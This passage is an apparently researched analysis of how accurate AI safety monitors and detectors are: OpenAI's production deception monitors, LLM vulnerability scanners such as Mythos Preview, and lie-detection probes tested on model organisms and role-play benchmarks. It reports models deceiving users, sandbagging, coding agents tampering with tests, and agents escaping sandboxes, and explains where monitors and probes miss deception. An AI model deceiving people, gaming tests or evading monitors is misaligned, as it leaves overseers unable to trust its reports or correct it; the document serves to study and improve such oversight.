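Some conclusions don't depend on the missing false-positive rate, f. If the monitor's recall was 84% in real traffic, at most 2.5% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 5.7% of o3's were deceptive by OpenAI's definition, which is itself open to dispute. If the monitor was also equally accurate on both models, the gap between them is 3.2 to 3.3 percentage points for any possible f, because subtracting one estimate from the other cancels f from the numerator. OpenAI's claim of an improvement is therefore much safer than either estimated rate.

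Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking "was deceptive 1.6% of the time" in production traffic, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. These figures also came from a monitor, but the card reports them without error rates. OpenAI described 1.6% as slightly lower than GPT-5's rate. A change of half a percentage point in the monitor's false-positive rate could explain that difference, but not the six-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI added two categories of deception, including asking for unnecessary confirmations, so totals from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

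OpenAI has also tested whether it can predict such rates before releasing a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model and had the new one write the next response. GPT-5 Thinking graded these responses, and real traffic after release, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but one form of cheating occurred in 35.2 per 100,000 turns, 21 times the predicted rate.

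This is good evidence that the simulation resembles real use, but it doesn't validate the grader. The same grader produced both rates, so its false alarms would appear in both and could strengthen the correlation. A false-positive rate of 0.035% would produce 35 flags per 100,000 turns even if there were no misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the grading procedures "have been validated but may be imperfect".

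More serious misbehaviour is rarer still, so the monitor's errors matter more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used a monitor that rates the severity of coding agents' behaviour from 0 to 4. In replayed tasks from inside the company, it gave 0.01% of responses a rating of 3. The false-positive rate at that level therefore can't have been much above 0.01%, which is impressive, but precision could still have been anywhere from zero to 100%.

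The card reports 97.6% recall on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled severity 3. It doesn't explain how the company found them, and its reviewers mainly read transcripts that the monitor has already rated 3 or 4. If the 21 came from that process, the test would leave out the cases the monitor tends to miss. OpenAI also removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to see how it would handle an unfamiliar kind. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severity-3 cases as 3, so the true rate of new kinds of misbehaviour could be more than twice the flagged rate.

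OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on 54,218 replayed coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless tasks, about 27 of each model's flags would be false, leaving about 7 real cases for Astra and 46 for Sol, a reduction of about 85%. False alarms would make both models look worse than they are and the improvement look smaller than it is.

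Severity 4 is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports that this rating has only appeared as a false positive or in synthetic tests of the monitor, so the rating's precision on real traffic has been zero so far. Even an excellent monitor would produce this result if such plans were much rarer than its false positives.

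## Checking the alarms: second stages, working proofs and the cost of review

Low precision matters less if someone can discard the false alarms quickly. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only 90 of the example detector's 5,085 alarms per 100,000 items are true positives, so a reviewer has to check about 57 alarms to find each one. That may be acceptable when a check takes little effort, such as glancing at a suspicious email.

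Software flaws take longer to check. For *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) spent more than 150 hours examining 355 warnings by hand, or about 25 minutes on each. That included working out why the false warnings arose, so deciding only whether each warning was real would be quicker. At the same pace, 57 reviews would take about 24 hours.

### What a second check can gain

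Suppose a second detector with the same error rates examines only the alarms, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. It confirms 81 of the 90 hits (90%) and about 250 of the 4,995 false alarms (5%). Precision rises from 1.8% to 24%, so the reviewer checks about four alarms per hit, but recall falls from 90% to 81%.

When a second check confirms an alarm, it multiplies the odds that the alarm is real by r₂/f₂, where r₂ is the share of real alarms it confirms and f₂ is the share of false alarms it confirms. The gain depends mostly on f₂, which rises if the two detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

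| Share of false alarms that the second check confirms | Hits left | False alarms left | Precision | Reviews per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 57 |
| 5% (independent errors) | 81 | 250 | 24% | 4 |
| 20% | 81 | 999 | 7.5% | 13 |
| 50% | 81 | 2,498 | 3.1% | 32 |
| 100% (repeats every verdict of the first) | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 57 |

Testers therefore need to measure f₂ on the first detector's false alarms. These are hard negatives, which look enough like positives that the first detector flagged them, so a rate measured on ordinary items will usually be too low.

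Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem if some false alarms pass all of them. If one in ten did, about 500 would remain after any number of checks, and precision could never exceed about 15%. Asking a model the same question again removes only the mistakes that vary from run to run. GPT-OSS-20b, for example, wrongly flagged the repaired FreeBSD function every time AISLE asked.

### New evidence and old assumptions

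A second check can work even with the same model if it makes the model look for something new. After a Gemma 4 31B scan of one FreeBSD subsystem left 30 findings, one of which was a real defect, clearbluejar added a filter that used the same model. For each finding, the model had to trace the code back to where outside data enters, search for the functions that call that code, and check whether an attacker controls the length in question. The filter rejected 25 of the 30 findings. The same step cut GPT-OSS-20b's findings from 21 to 4.

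The effect on recall is less clear. clearbluejar doesn't say whether the real defect was among the five findings the filter kept. If it was, precision rose from 3% to 20%. If it wasn't, the filter discarded the only real finding. When clearbluejar separately gave the filter a report of the known FreeBSD flaw, the filter kept it in all five runs, but those runs all tested the same single positive.

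Rechecking a finding from the same starting assumptions seems to help much less. Li and colleagues ran five specialised detectors, all based on language models, on current versions of open-source projects. Two of them, RepoAudit and IRIS, use a model to re-examine each suspicious path through the code and remove false alarms. With the models their developers had originally used, 93% of RepoAudit's warnings and 98% of IRIS's were still false after this check.

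IRIS first asks a model which operations in a project are dangerous when they receive outside data. Conventional analysis then traces data to those operations, and a model reviews the resulting paths. In some projects the first step listed `Map.put()` as dangerous, though it just stores a value in a table. Harmless operations that IRIS had classed as dangerous caused about 88% of its false alarms, and the final review evidently didn't correct most of them. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 reduced IRIS's warnings from an average of 232 per project to 22, but 79% of those were still false.

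Across all the tools, including conventional ones, this kind of mistake caused 63% of the 5,896 false alarms. Another 15% arose because the tool didn't follow the code far enough. For example, Claude Code reported a memory leak in a function that returned without freeing some memory, but its caller freed that memory. In a further 9%, the tool missed a safeguard or clean-up step.

False alarms also come in clusters. The conventional analyser CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings about one multimedia project, and 4,827 of them stemmed from the programmers' convention of not checking certain return values that the functions guarantee. Such clusters mean that errors are unlikely to be independent, but review can also take less work than calculated above, because a reviewer who learns of the convention can dismiss thousands of warnings at once.

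### How often coding agents are right

General coding agents, which can search a project and run commands, raise far fewer alarms than the specialised tools. The table compares Li and colleagues' results with those of an earlier test, Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025). The counts of real flaws for the two newer agents are calculated from the published rates.

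| Agent and model | Code | Findings | Real | Precision | Who judged the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 11 Python web applications | 330 | 46 | 14% | Semgrep's researchers |
| Codex, o4-mini | the same | 115 | 21 | 18% | Semgrep's researchers |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 24 C/C++ and Java projects | 131 | 28 | 21% | Codex, with human checks on a sample |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | the same | 44 | 35 | 80% | Codex, with human checks on a sample |

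Semgrep's figures measure precision, although it calls them true-positive rates, a term that usually means recall. Semgrep also used a strongly leading prompt, telling the agents that someone had reported "several" vulnerabilities of a given type and asking for all of them. The models are long out of date, and the two tests used different code, so the table doesn't measure progress. But it shows that precision can differ greatly between two agents on the same projects.

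Li and colleagues suggest that Codex did better than Claude Code because it investigated more before reporting, making 32 tool calls per warning compared with 21. Codex cost more per warning ($2.93 against $1.77) but less per real flaw found (about $3.70 against $8.30). However, on a separate set of 265 known flaws, Codex found 62% and Claude Code found 72%. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) also reports cost per true positive, alongside precision and recall, in a benchmark of the company's own product.

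The 80% is questionable because Codex judged its own warnings. A misunderstanding that led it to report a flaw could also have led it to confirm the report. Li and colleagues checked 621 of the labels by hand and found 94% correct. For each tool and project, they sampled up to five warnings labelled real and up to five labelled false, which should have covered all 44 of Codex's warnings. But they give the accuracy only for all tools together, so the 35 or so wrong labels could include many of Codex's warnings or none.

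### Proof by running the program

Reading code can mislead people as well as models. In Semgrep's test, many findings of one flaw, which lets a user reach someone else's data by changing an identifier, looked right at first. The researchers had to test most of them on a running application to be sure, which greatly lowered the measured precision.

A stricter second stage requires the detector to produce an input that crashes the program or a test that breaks a security rule, and then runs it. A mistaken claim about the code can't produce a crash, because the result comes from the program itself. If this stage confirmed 60% of the example detector's hits and one in 1,000 of its false alarms, it would leave 54 hits and 5 false alarms per 100,000 items. Precision would be 92%, even at a prevalence of 0.1%, but recall would fall to 54%.

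The lost hits are flaws that the detector can't trigger. Some need rare timing or unusual hardware, and others don't make the program crash. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe. This stage should lose less recall as models get better at building attacks.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview has a lower false-alarm rate partly because it can write working attacks, which lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real. The number of flaws found is weaker evidence of progress. In May, serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but spending on the search had probably risen sharply too.

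A working proof can still be wrong. A test may call a function with an input that the rest of the program would never pass to it. The crash may also come from a real bug that an attacker gains nothing from, and the project's maintainers decide whether that counts as a vulnerability.

### Benchmarks in which every target is vulnerable

Several benchmarks of AI models' hacking ability use working proofs for scoring. The best known is CyberGym, which contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has reported results on it in its models' system cards. Epoch AI describes the procedure:

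1. The model receives a description of a known vulnerability.
2. It writes code meant to crash the program by exploiting that vulnerability.
3. The attempt succeeds only if the vulnerable version crashes and the patched version does not.

A model can't get a high score by calling everything vulnerable, as it could in a test that required only a verdict. Testing against the patched version also exposes crashes that have some other cause. This matters because leading models cause some crash more than 95% of the time when any crash counts, according to an Anthropic finding cited by Epoch AI.

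According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the best CyberGym scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic calls CyberGym a "vulnerability-finding benchmark", but its task descriptions give the model much of what it would otherwise have to find. Epoch AI now considers the benchmark essentially saturated.

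Every target in CyberGym contains a flaw, so the score doesn't show what a model would do with sound code. CyberGym uses the patched version to check the model's proof, but the model never has to decide whether that version is safe. A failed attempt only lowers the success rate, whereas in real use it might produce a confident report that someone has to read.

A benchmark can withhold the description of the flaw and still fail to measure false alarms. In Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, models have to find and exploit flaws in 405 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, given only the code. Mythos Preview succeeded on all of them, but real attackers had already exploited all 405, so there were no secure contracts on which it could raise a false alarm. Testers could add patched programs, or programs with no known exploits, to such benchmarks and count how many flaws a model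 reports in them, with and without a working proof.

### How many Mythos findings were real

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity rating for 89% of them. In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie called this "impressive, but incomplete". They wanted to know how often Mythos flagged code without flaws before anyone filtered its output. They argued that without this figure, readers couldn't tell whether the showcased discoveries were typical.

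Anthropic has since published much more about its scans of open-source software. The May figures come from *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), an update on the company's programme for securing important software, and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which quoted the total reported to maintainers. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) and include findings by other Claude models.

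| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752, all rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,376, of any severity |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |

Six outside security firms did nearly all the reviewing, and they try to reproduce each problem before confirming it. The precision of 94% on more than 6,000 findings partly answers Schneier and Lie's question. It is strong evidence that false alarms don't swamp Mythos's discoveries the way they did in the scans with small models.

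It is partial because the firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious. Overall precision could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed candidate is false, to 99%, if every one is real. The figure is probably much closer to the top, but only reviewing a random sample of the remaining candidates could show how close. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or hypothesis "before any triage", but doesn't make clear whether that includes ideas the model rejected itself.

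The result also depends on what counts as a positive. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. In the May batch, reviewers confirmed 90.6% of the findings as real but only 62.4% as both real and of high or critical severity. So 69% of the real findings kept their high or critical rating, well below the 89% agreement on the first 198 findings, although the two measures aren't identical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe.

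Critics have also focused on the small number of fixes. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that so few flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger with all 37,966 candidates and called the result a "staggering failure". VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also doubts the 94.2% figure because the ledger marks 1,654 findings as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn.

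Comparing patches with all candidates is unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches for 5,087 reported findings, or 12%. Even then, a missing patch may only mean that the maintainers are busy. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and also concluded that only part of the criticism holds.

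Duplicates and withdrawals could lower the measured precision, but not by enough to reverse the conclusion. Even if all of them were among the 6,009 confirmed findings, precision would be 83% after removing the duplicates and counting every withdrawn finding as a false alarm.

### Who does the checking

Review takes a lot of work even when precision is high, because someone has to confirm the real findings too. On 8 October, Anthropic reported over 29,000 candidate flaws and about 6,000 reviews, and described human checking as its bottleneck. By 2 November there were nearly 9,000 more candidates but only about 400 more reviews. At 25 minutes each, the 31,590 still unreviewed would take more than 13,000 hours, and reproducing a flaw and writing a report probably takes longer than 25 minutes.

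Some of the review work falls to the volunteers who maintain the software. In both May and November, most of the findings Anthropic had reported to maintainers had not gone through outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them unreviewed. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to slow down.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended the project's bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. The bounty had paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. Mythos did much better than those reports, but curl's maintainers confirmed only one of the five vulnerabilities it reported, and that one was of low severity. According to Garrity, three of the other four were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug, while Epoch AI counts all four as false alarms.

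Prevalence may explain much of the gap between one in five and 94%. Curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. A scanner that finds 60 flaws and raises four false alarms has a precision of 94%. If other tools had already removed 59 of those flaws, the same scanner would find one flaw and raise the same four false alarms, for a precision of 20%.

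In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans the code of projects that sign up. VulnCheck says the service leaves maintainers to validate the reports. Of 34 published reports to curl, the maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine. Precision was 24% on the 25 assessed reports, and the final figure must be between 18% and 44%, depending on the other nine.

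VulnCheck takes this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's 94.2%, but the two figures measure different things. The security firms count a real bug as valid even if the maintainers won't fix it, whereas curl's maintainers decide whether it is a vulnerability in their program. The firms also reviewed findings from hundreds of projects, most of which had probably been searched less thoroughly than curl. Still, the lower figure determines the workload for curl's maintainers, who have so far had to assess about four reports for each minor flaw they confirmed.

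## Deception detectors: scoring when the truth is uncertain

Programmers can often check a reported memory flaw by running the code, but nobody has an equivalent test for lies. When a language model says something false, it may be lying, mistaken or playing a role, and the words can be the same in all three cases. A deception detector's recall and false-positive rate are therefore calculated from labels that may be wrong.

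### What the detectors look for

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone else a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Many detectors have a simpler target, lying, which means asserting something the model represents as false, whatever the motive.

There are two main methods. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum:

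score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to responses they have labelled honest or deceptive. Much later work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who trained their probe on simple factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or to deceive.

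The other method has a second model read the transcript, sometimes including the chain of thought. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked GPT-5.5 Pro to rate from 0 to 10 how sure it was that a model had lied, and counted a rating of 8 or more as an alarm. This method needs no access to activations, but it will miss a lie that leaves no trace in the text. A probe might still catch that lie, which is the main reason to build probes.

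### Why the labels are hard to trust

Smith and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also co-wrote the linear-probe paper. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Measuring a detector takes examples that testers can confidently label deceptive or honest.
2. The wording of a response doesn't settle the label, which depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.
3. Testers have to infer both from behaviour. With an animal, they can assume goals such as food and safety, then work out its beliefs from its actions. A language model's goals are unclear, its beliefs shift with the prompt, and a chat model takes few actions that could contradict its words.
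4. Models seldom deceive people unprompted in tests, so researchers tell them to lie, give them a deceptive character to play or script a scenario around them. The resulting falsehoods may have an innocent explanation.
5. A high score on such examples therefore doesn't show that a detector would catch strategic deception, and a low score doesn't show that it would fail.

Deceptive behaviour can also be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without any theory of what they think, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. Smith and colleagues consider a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice to be closer to the opossum. To tell reflexive from strategic deception, testers have to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes with the target's beliefs.

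### Their case studies

The MASK benchmark pressures models to say false things. In one item, the model is a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice. MASK counts the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemini was writing fiction.

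Smith and colleagues then asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. All but Gemma 3 27B rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than real prompts. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking about realism may have prompted the models to doubt the prompts, so the results don't prove that a model recognizes a prompt as fictional while answering it.

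MASK can also mislabel a deceptive response as honest. In another item, a visitor asks whether a church's staff know of any rodents. The model admitted that they did, but made up the claim that the rodents were nowhere near the sanctuary. MASK labelled the response honest because it checks only whether the model lied about the staff's knowledge.

In the insider-trading scenario, a model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which trades on a tip and may then deny it to its boss. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses four test sets from the linear-probe paper. Two come from this scenario, one is called Roleplaying, and the fourth covers sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), so the doubt about role-play also applies to much of the evidence for that probe.

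A third case comes from an early version of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by open models that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. The user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. It seems to have been refusing within the format allowed, since a model trying to fool the user probably wouldn't reveal that its answer was wrong. Kretschmar and colleagues have since toned down the prompt.

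Prompts may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. When they later said it could stop role-playing, it kept the new identity, although the same words almost always made it drop a MASK character. It didn't keep the identity when the original prompt was "Pretend you are Qwen". If Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, a detector would be right not to flag the claim as a lie, but a test that labelled it a lie would count that as a miss.

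### The workarounds

One response is to look for statements the model knows are false, regardless of its intent. Smith and colleagues think this is promising, because strategic deception usually involves saying something false, and falsehoods are easier to collect than examples of strategic deception. But testers still have to know what the model believes, which is unclear when it is role-playing.

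von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settle the role-play question by definition. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even when it fits the character. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half of them given in the role of flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs. Many of the eight published probes they tried failed to separate truth from falsehood, especially when both answers appeared under the same character's instructions.

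Probes meant to detect truth can track something else, seemingly because truth usually coincides with other things in the training data. In one check, the model was told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, and the probe compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. Some probes tracked whether the answer followed the instruction instead of whether it was true, and others tracked how likely the model was to produce it. Every earlier probe failed at least one of three such checks, but a new probe trained on data that separated truth from obedience passed all three.

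Another workaround is to take labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label "deceptive" is fairly safe. But deception that the model doesn't write down gets labeled "honest". Suppose a model deceives 100 times and states its intention in 60 of those cases. A detector that catches those 60 and misses the other 40 will appear to have perfect recall, when its real recall is 60%.

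Researchers can also fine-tune a model to hold a secret and deny it. These "model organisms" provide lies on demand, but Smith and colleagues point out that training shapes what a model says more directly than what it believes. The model may have learned to recite a denial without believing the denial is false, so testers still need a separate way to check whether it is lying.

Natural cases avoid the artificial set-up, and an agent's actions can contradict its statements. But they are harder to interpret, because a coding agent that tampers with a test may only be repeating something that training rewarded. In 2025, Smith and colleagues doubted whether models yet deceived strategically outside constructed tests. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes and tried to mislead people. Examples are therefore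 less scarce, but someone still has to establish why each agent acted as it did.

The remaining option is to hope that detectors trained on simple lies will also catch strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could show this had worked without the missing examples of strategic lies, though they don't claim it will fail.

### The best reply so far

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, accept most of this criticism and tried to build better examples. They trained 13 model organisms that reason openly about a secret and deny it in their answers. In one family, each model is trained to believe that the user is a particular gender but claims not to know. The team kept only responses whose reasoning showed the belief, then checked whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires choosing a masculine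 or feminine verb form. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B used the trained gender in 78% of such tasks, compared with 49% for a similar model from Liars' Bench.

This is much stronger evidence of belief than a denial alone. On these models, three detectors that didn't read the reasoning had median balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.65, down from 0.81–0.85 on lies the team had simply prompted. The linear probe fell to 0.52 but still had an AUROC of 0.75, so part of the problem was that its threshold no longer fit.

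The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82. Cooney and colleagues explain that this result is partly circular, because they had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the lie. Any team that must prove a lie before using it in a test will tend to leave out the lies that are hardest to prove.

They also distinguish a strong hope for detectors from a weak one. The strong hope is that a detector could support claims such as "this model doesn't believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence, which they consider far out of reach. The weak hope is that a detector helps auditors catch bad behaviour, even if it responds to something that is only correlated with lying. Testers can check the weak hope without knowing what the model believes, because they only need to know whether the model misbehaved.

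*Telling FIBS* offers the most encouraging results for the strong hope. It trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts in which the text itself shows whether the last answer is false. It then tested two model organisms that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same denial is a lie only when that model gives it. With the reasoning removed, no reader of the transcript could do better than chance. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

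The probe's training data contained no hidden-goal lies of this sort, so the probe can't simply have memorised them. It might still be detecting a goal that fine-tuning made prominent rather than the lie about it. The label also depends on the assumption that training gave the model a belief, which Smith and colleagues question.

### What label errors do to the scores

Suppose a test has 10,000 responses labelled honest, of which 100 (1%) are in fact deceptive. A perfect detector flags those 100 and nothing else, but the tester counts them as false alarms and reports a false-positive rate of 1%. In general, if a share e of the items labelled honest are deceptive, and the detector catches them as often as other deceptive items, then

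measured false-positive rate = e × r + (1 − e) × f

where r is the true recall and f the true false-positive rate. The table uses e = 1% and perfect recall.

| True false-positive rate | Measured rate | True precision at 0.1% prevalence | Precision inferred from the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 100% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 50% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

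The labelling errors hardly affect the assessment of the worst detector, but they make the best two look almost the same. They also limit recall at strict thresholds. If the tester requires a measured false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector can flag only 10 of the 10,000 responses labelled honest. It can then catch at most a tenth of the 100 mislabelled ones, and its recall on other deceptive responses will be about as low.

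A tester can correct for e only by knowing it very precisely. For the detector in the second row, an estimate of 0.9% instead of 1% would double the calculated false-positive rate to 0.2%, and an estimate of 1.1% would reduce it to zero. *Telling FIBS* reports a label error rate of 0.74% in its training data, with an interval of 0.57–0.99%. That rate is low for this field, but it is based on agreement with Claude Fable 5, and the interval is 0.42 percentage points wide, which is larger than a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

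Labels that repeat a detector's own mistakes make it look more accurate than it is, as in Foody's simulation. That would happen here if the labeller and the detector missed the same subtle lies.

Honest items labelled deceptive mainly lower the measured recall. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B's responses in a Liars' Bench set built on dangerous questions. The checking model disagreed with the key for 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of 66% and a false-positive rate of 13%. The real effect is probably smaller, since a model that abandons an answer it consistently gave elsewhere may be lying even if that answer was wrong.

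A tester can treat nearly all of a large random sample of code as harmless, but deception may be too common to do the same with model responses. OpenAI's monitor flagged about 2% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, and if even half of those flags were right, about 1% of ordinary traffic would be deceptive.

### What the published scores imply

The linear probe's best-known result is a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce it on the Roleplaying set only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, where the threshold was set from the scores of individual tokens instead of each response's average score. With the threshold corrected, recall fell to 73.2%. Since the correction made the threshold stricter, the original 96% must have come with a false-positive rate above 1%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*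 (2026) also rebuilds the probe and reports an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 86.7%. In both replications, the false-positive rate comes from ordinary replies to everyday instructions, which are easier to classify correctly than honest answers given under pressure.

Liars' Bench found balanced accuracy near chance for such probes in many settings, which would leave precision little higher than the prevalence of lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested seven kinds of probe on four of the Liars' Bench datasets. It reports AUROC and recall at a score threshold of 0.5 and leaves strict false-positive limits to future work, but a minimum false-positive rate can be calculated from these figures. In the Convincing Game set, where a model tries to persuade the user of something false about itself, a logistic probe on Mistral Small caught 99% of the lies at that threshold,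 with an AUROC of 0.84. Lowering the threshold can't reduce recall, so if f is the share of honest responses flagged at 0.5, the area under the ROC curve must be at least 0.99 × (1 − f). With an AUROC of 0.84, the probe must have wrongly flagged at least about 15% of honest responses.

On a set where models deny having dangerous knowledge, the same probe's AUROC was 0.13, meaning it scored honest answers above lies 87% of the time. A probe trained on half of that set reached 0.95 on the other half. The activations did separate lies from honest answers, but the pattern the first probe had learned from other lies ranked them in the wrong order.

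The study of lie detectors in preference learning used DolusChat, whose prompts give an assistant a sensitive fact. For example, an activist asks how her protest is going, and the assistant knows that her personal data has leaked. The deceptive reply praises her preparations and omits the leak. *Telling FIBS* excludes statements that are misleading but true, so the same reply could be a positive in one study and a negative in the other.

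Hollinsworth and colleagues used the detector to choose which responses received an expensive, reliable judgment during training. Afterwards, they counted a deceptive response as undetected if the detector scored it below 0.999. This strict threshold applies to the score and doesn't imply a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With detectors set to 99% recall during training, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. GPT-4o labeled which responses were deceptive and matched human labels 86% of the time, so the trend is more trustworthy than either percentage.

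*AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on agents that falsify things. It replayed Gemini's sessions through GLM-4.7-Flash and read GLM's activations, so the probe could respond only to what was in the record, not to Gemini's internal state. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive sessions at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%.

The table shows what precision these results would give, taking the labels as correct.

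| Test | Positives | Negatives | Reported result | Precision at 1% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, original threshold | Role-played lies | Ordinary replies | 96% recall at a stated 1% false-positive rate | 49% | 8.8% |
| Linear probe, *Censored LLMs* | Role-played lies | Ordinary replies | 86.7% recall at 1% | 47% | 8.0% |
| Linear probe, corrected by Cooney and colleagues | Role-played lies | Ordinary replies | 73.2% recall at 1% | 43% | 6.8% |
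| Moustafa and colleagues, Convincing Game | False claims about itself | Honest answers | AUROC 0.84, 99% recall | at most 7% | at most 0.7% |
| Preference learning, detector trained on DolusChat | Deceptive replies | Truthful replies | 90% recall at under 3% | at least 23% | at least 2.9% |
| Preference learning, Qwen detector trained on MASK | Deceptive replies | Truthful replies | 90% recall at over 30% | at most 2.9% | at most 0.3% |
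| *AgentDecept* | Sessions with falsification | Neutral turns | 56.8% recall at 2% | at most 22% | at most 2.8% |
| *Telling FIBS*, hidden goals | False denials | True denials | 94% recall at 3% | 24% | 3.0% |

The dispute over the linear probe's recall makes little difference to its precision, which depends far more on whether the false-positive rate is really 1%. The precision figures based on *AgentDecept* are upper limits because *AgentDecept* counts false alarms per turn but hits per session. If both were counted per session, with ten turns per session and independent errors, precision at 1% prevalence would drop to about 3%.

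No detector's alarms would be mostly correct at either prevalence, unless the detectors with only a lower limit did much better than that limit. The rows aren't a ranking, because some of the negatives are much harder than others. The hardest negatives are honest answers from a model under pressure to lie, and their labels are also the least certain.

Smith and colleagues suggest one way to avoid labelling individual responses. Two equally good AI models play a game that rewards lying, and only one of them gets the detector. If that model wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is useful. But the detector might only have learned that certain roles in the game tend to lie, so the test needs several different games. The win rate also doesn't measure how many honest statements the detector flagged, so it can't be converted into a precision for real use.

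## What published tests of content filters and agent monitors report

Companies that filter chatbot conversations have an advantage over researchers who test deception detectors, because they can run a filter on many real conversations, nearly all harmless, and count how often it flags one. Researchers who test agent monitors usually have to construct both the misbehaviour and the harmless cases.

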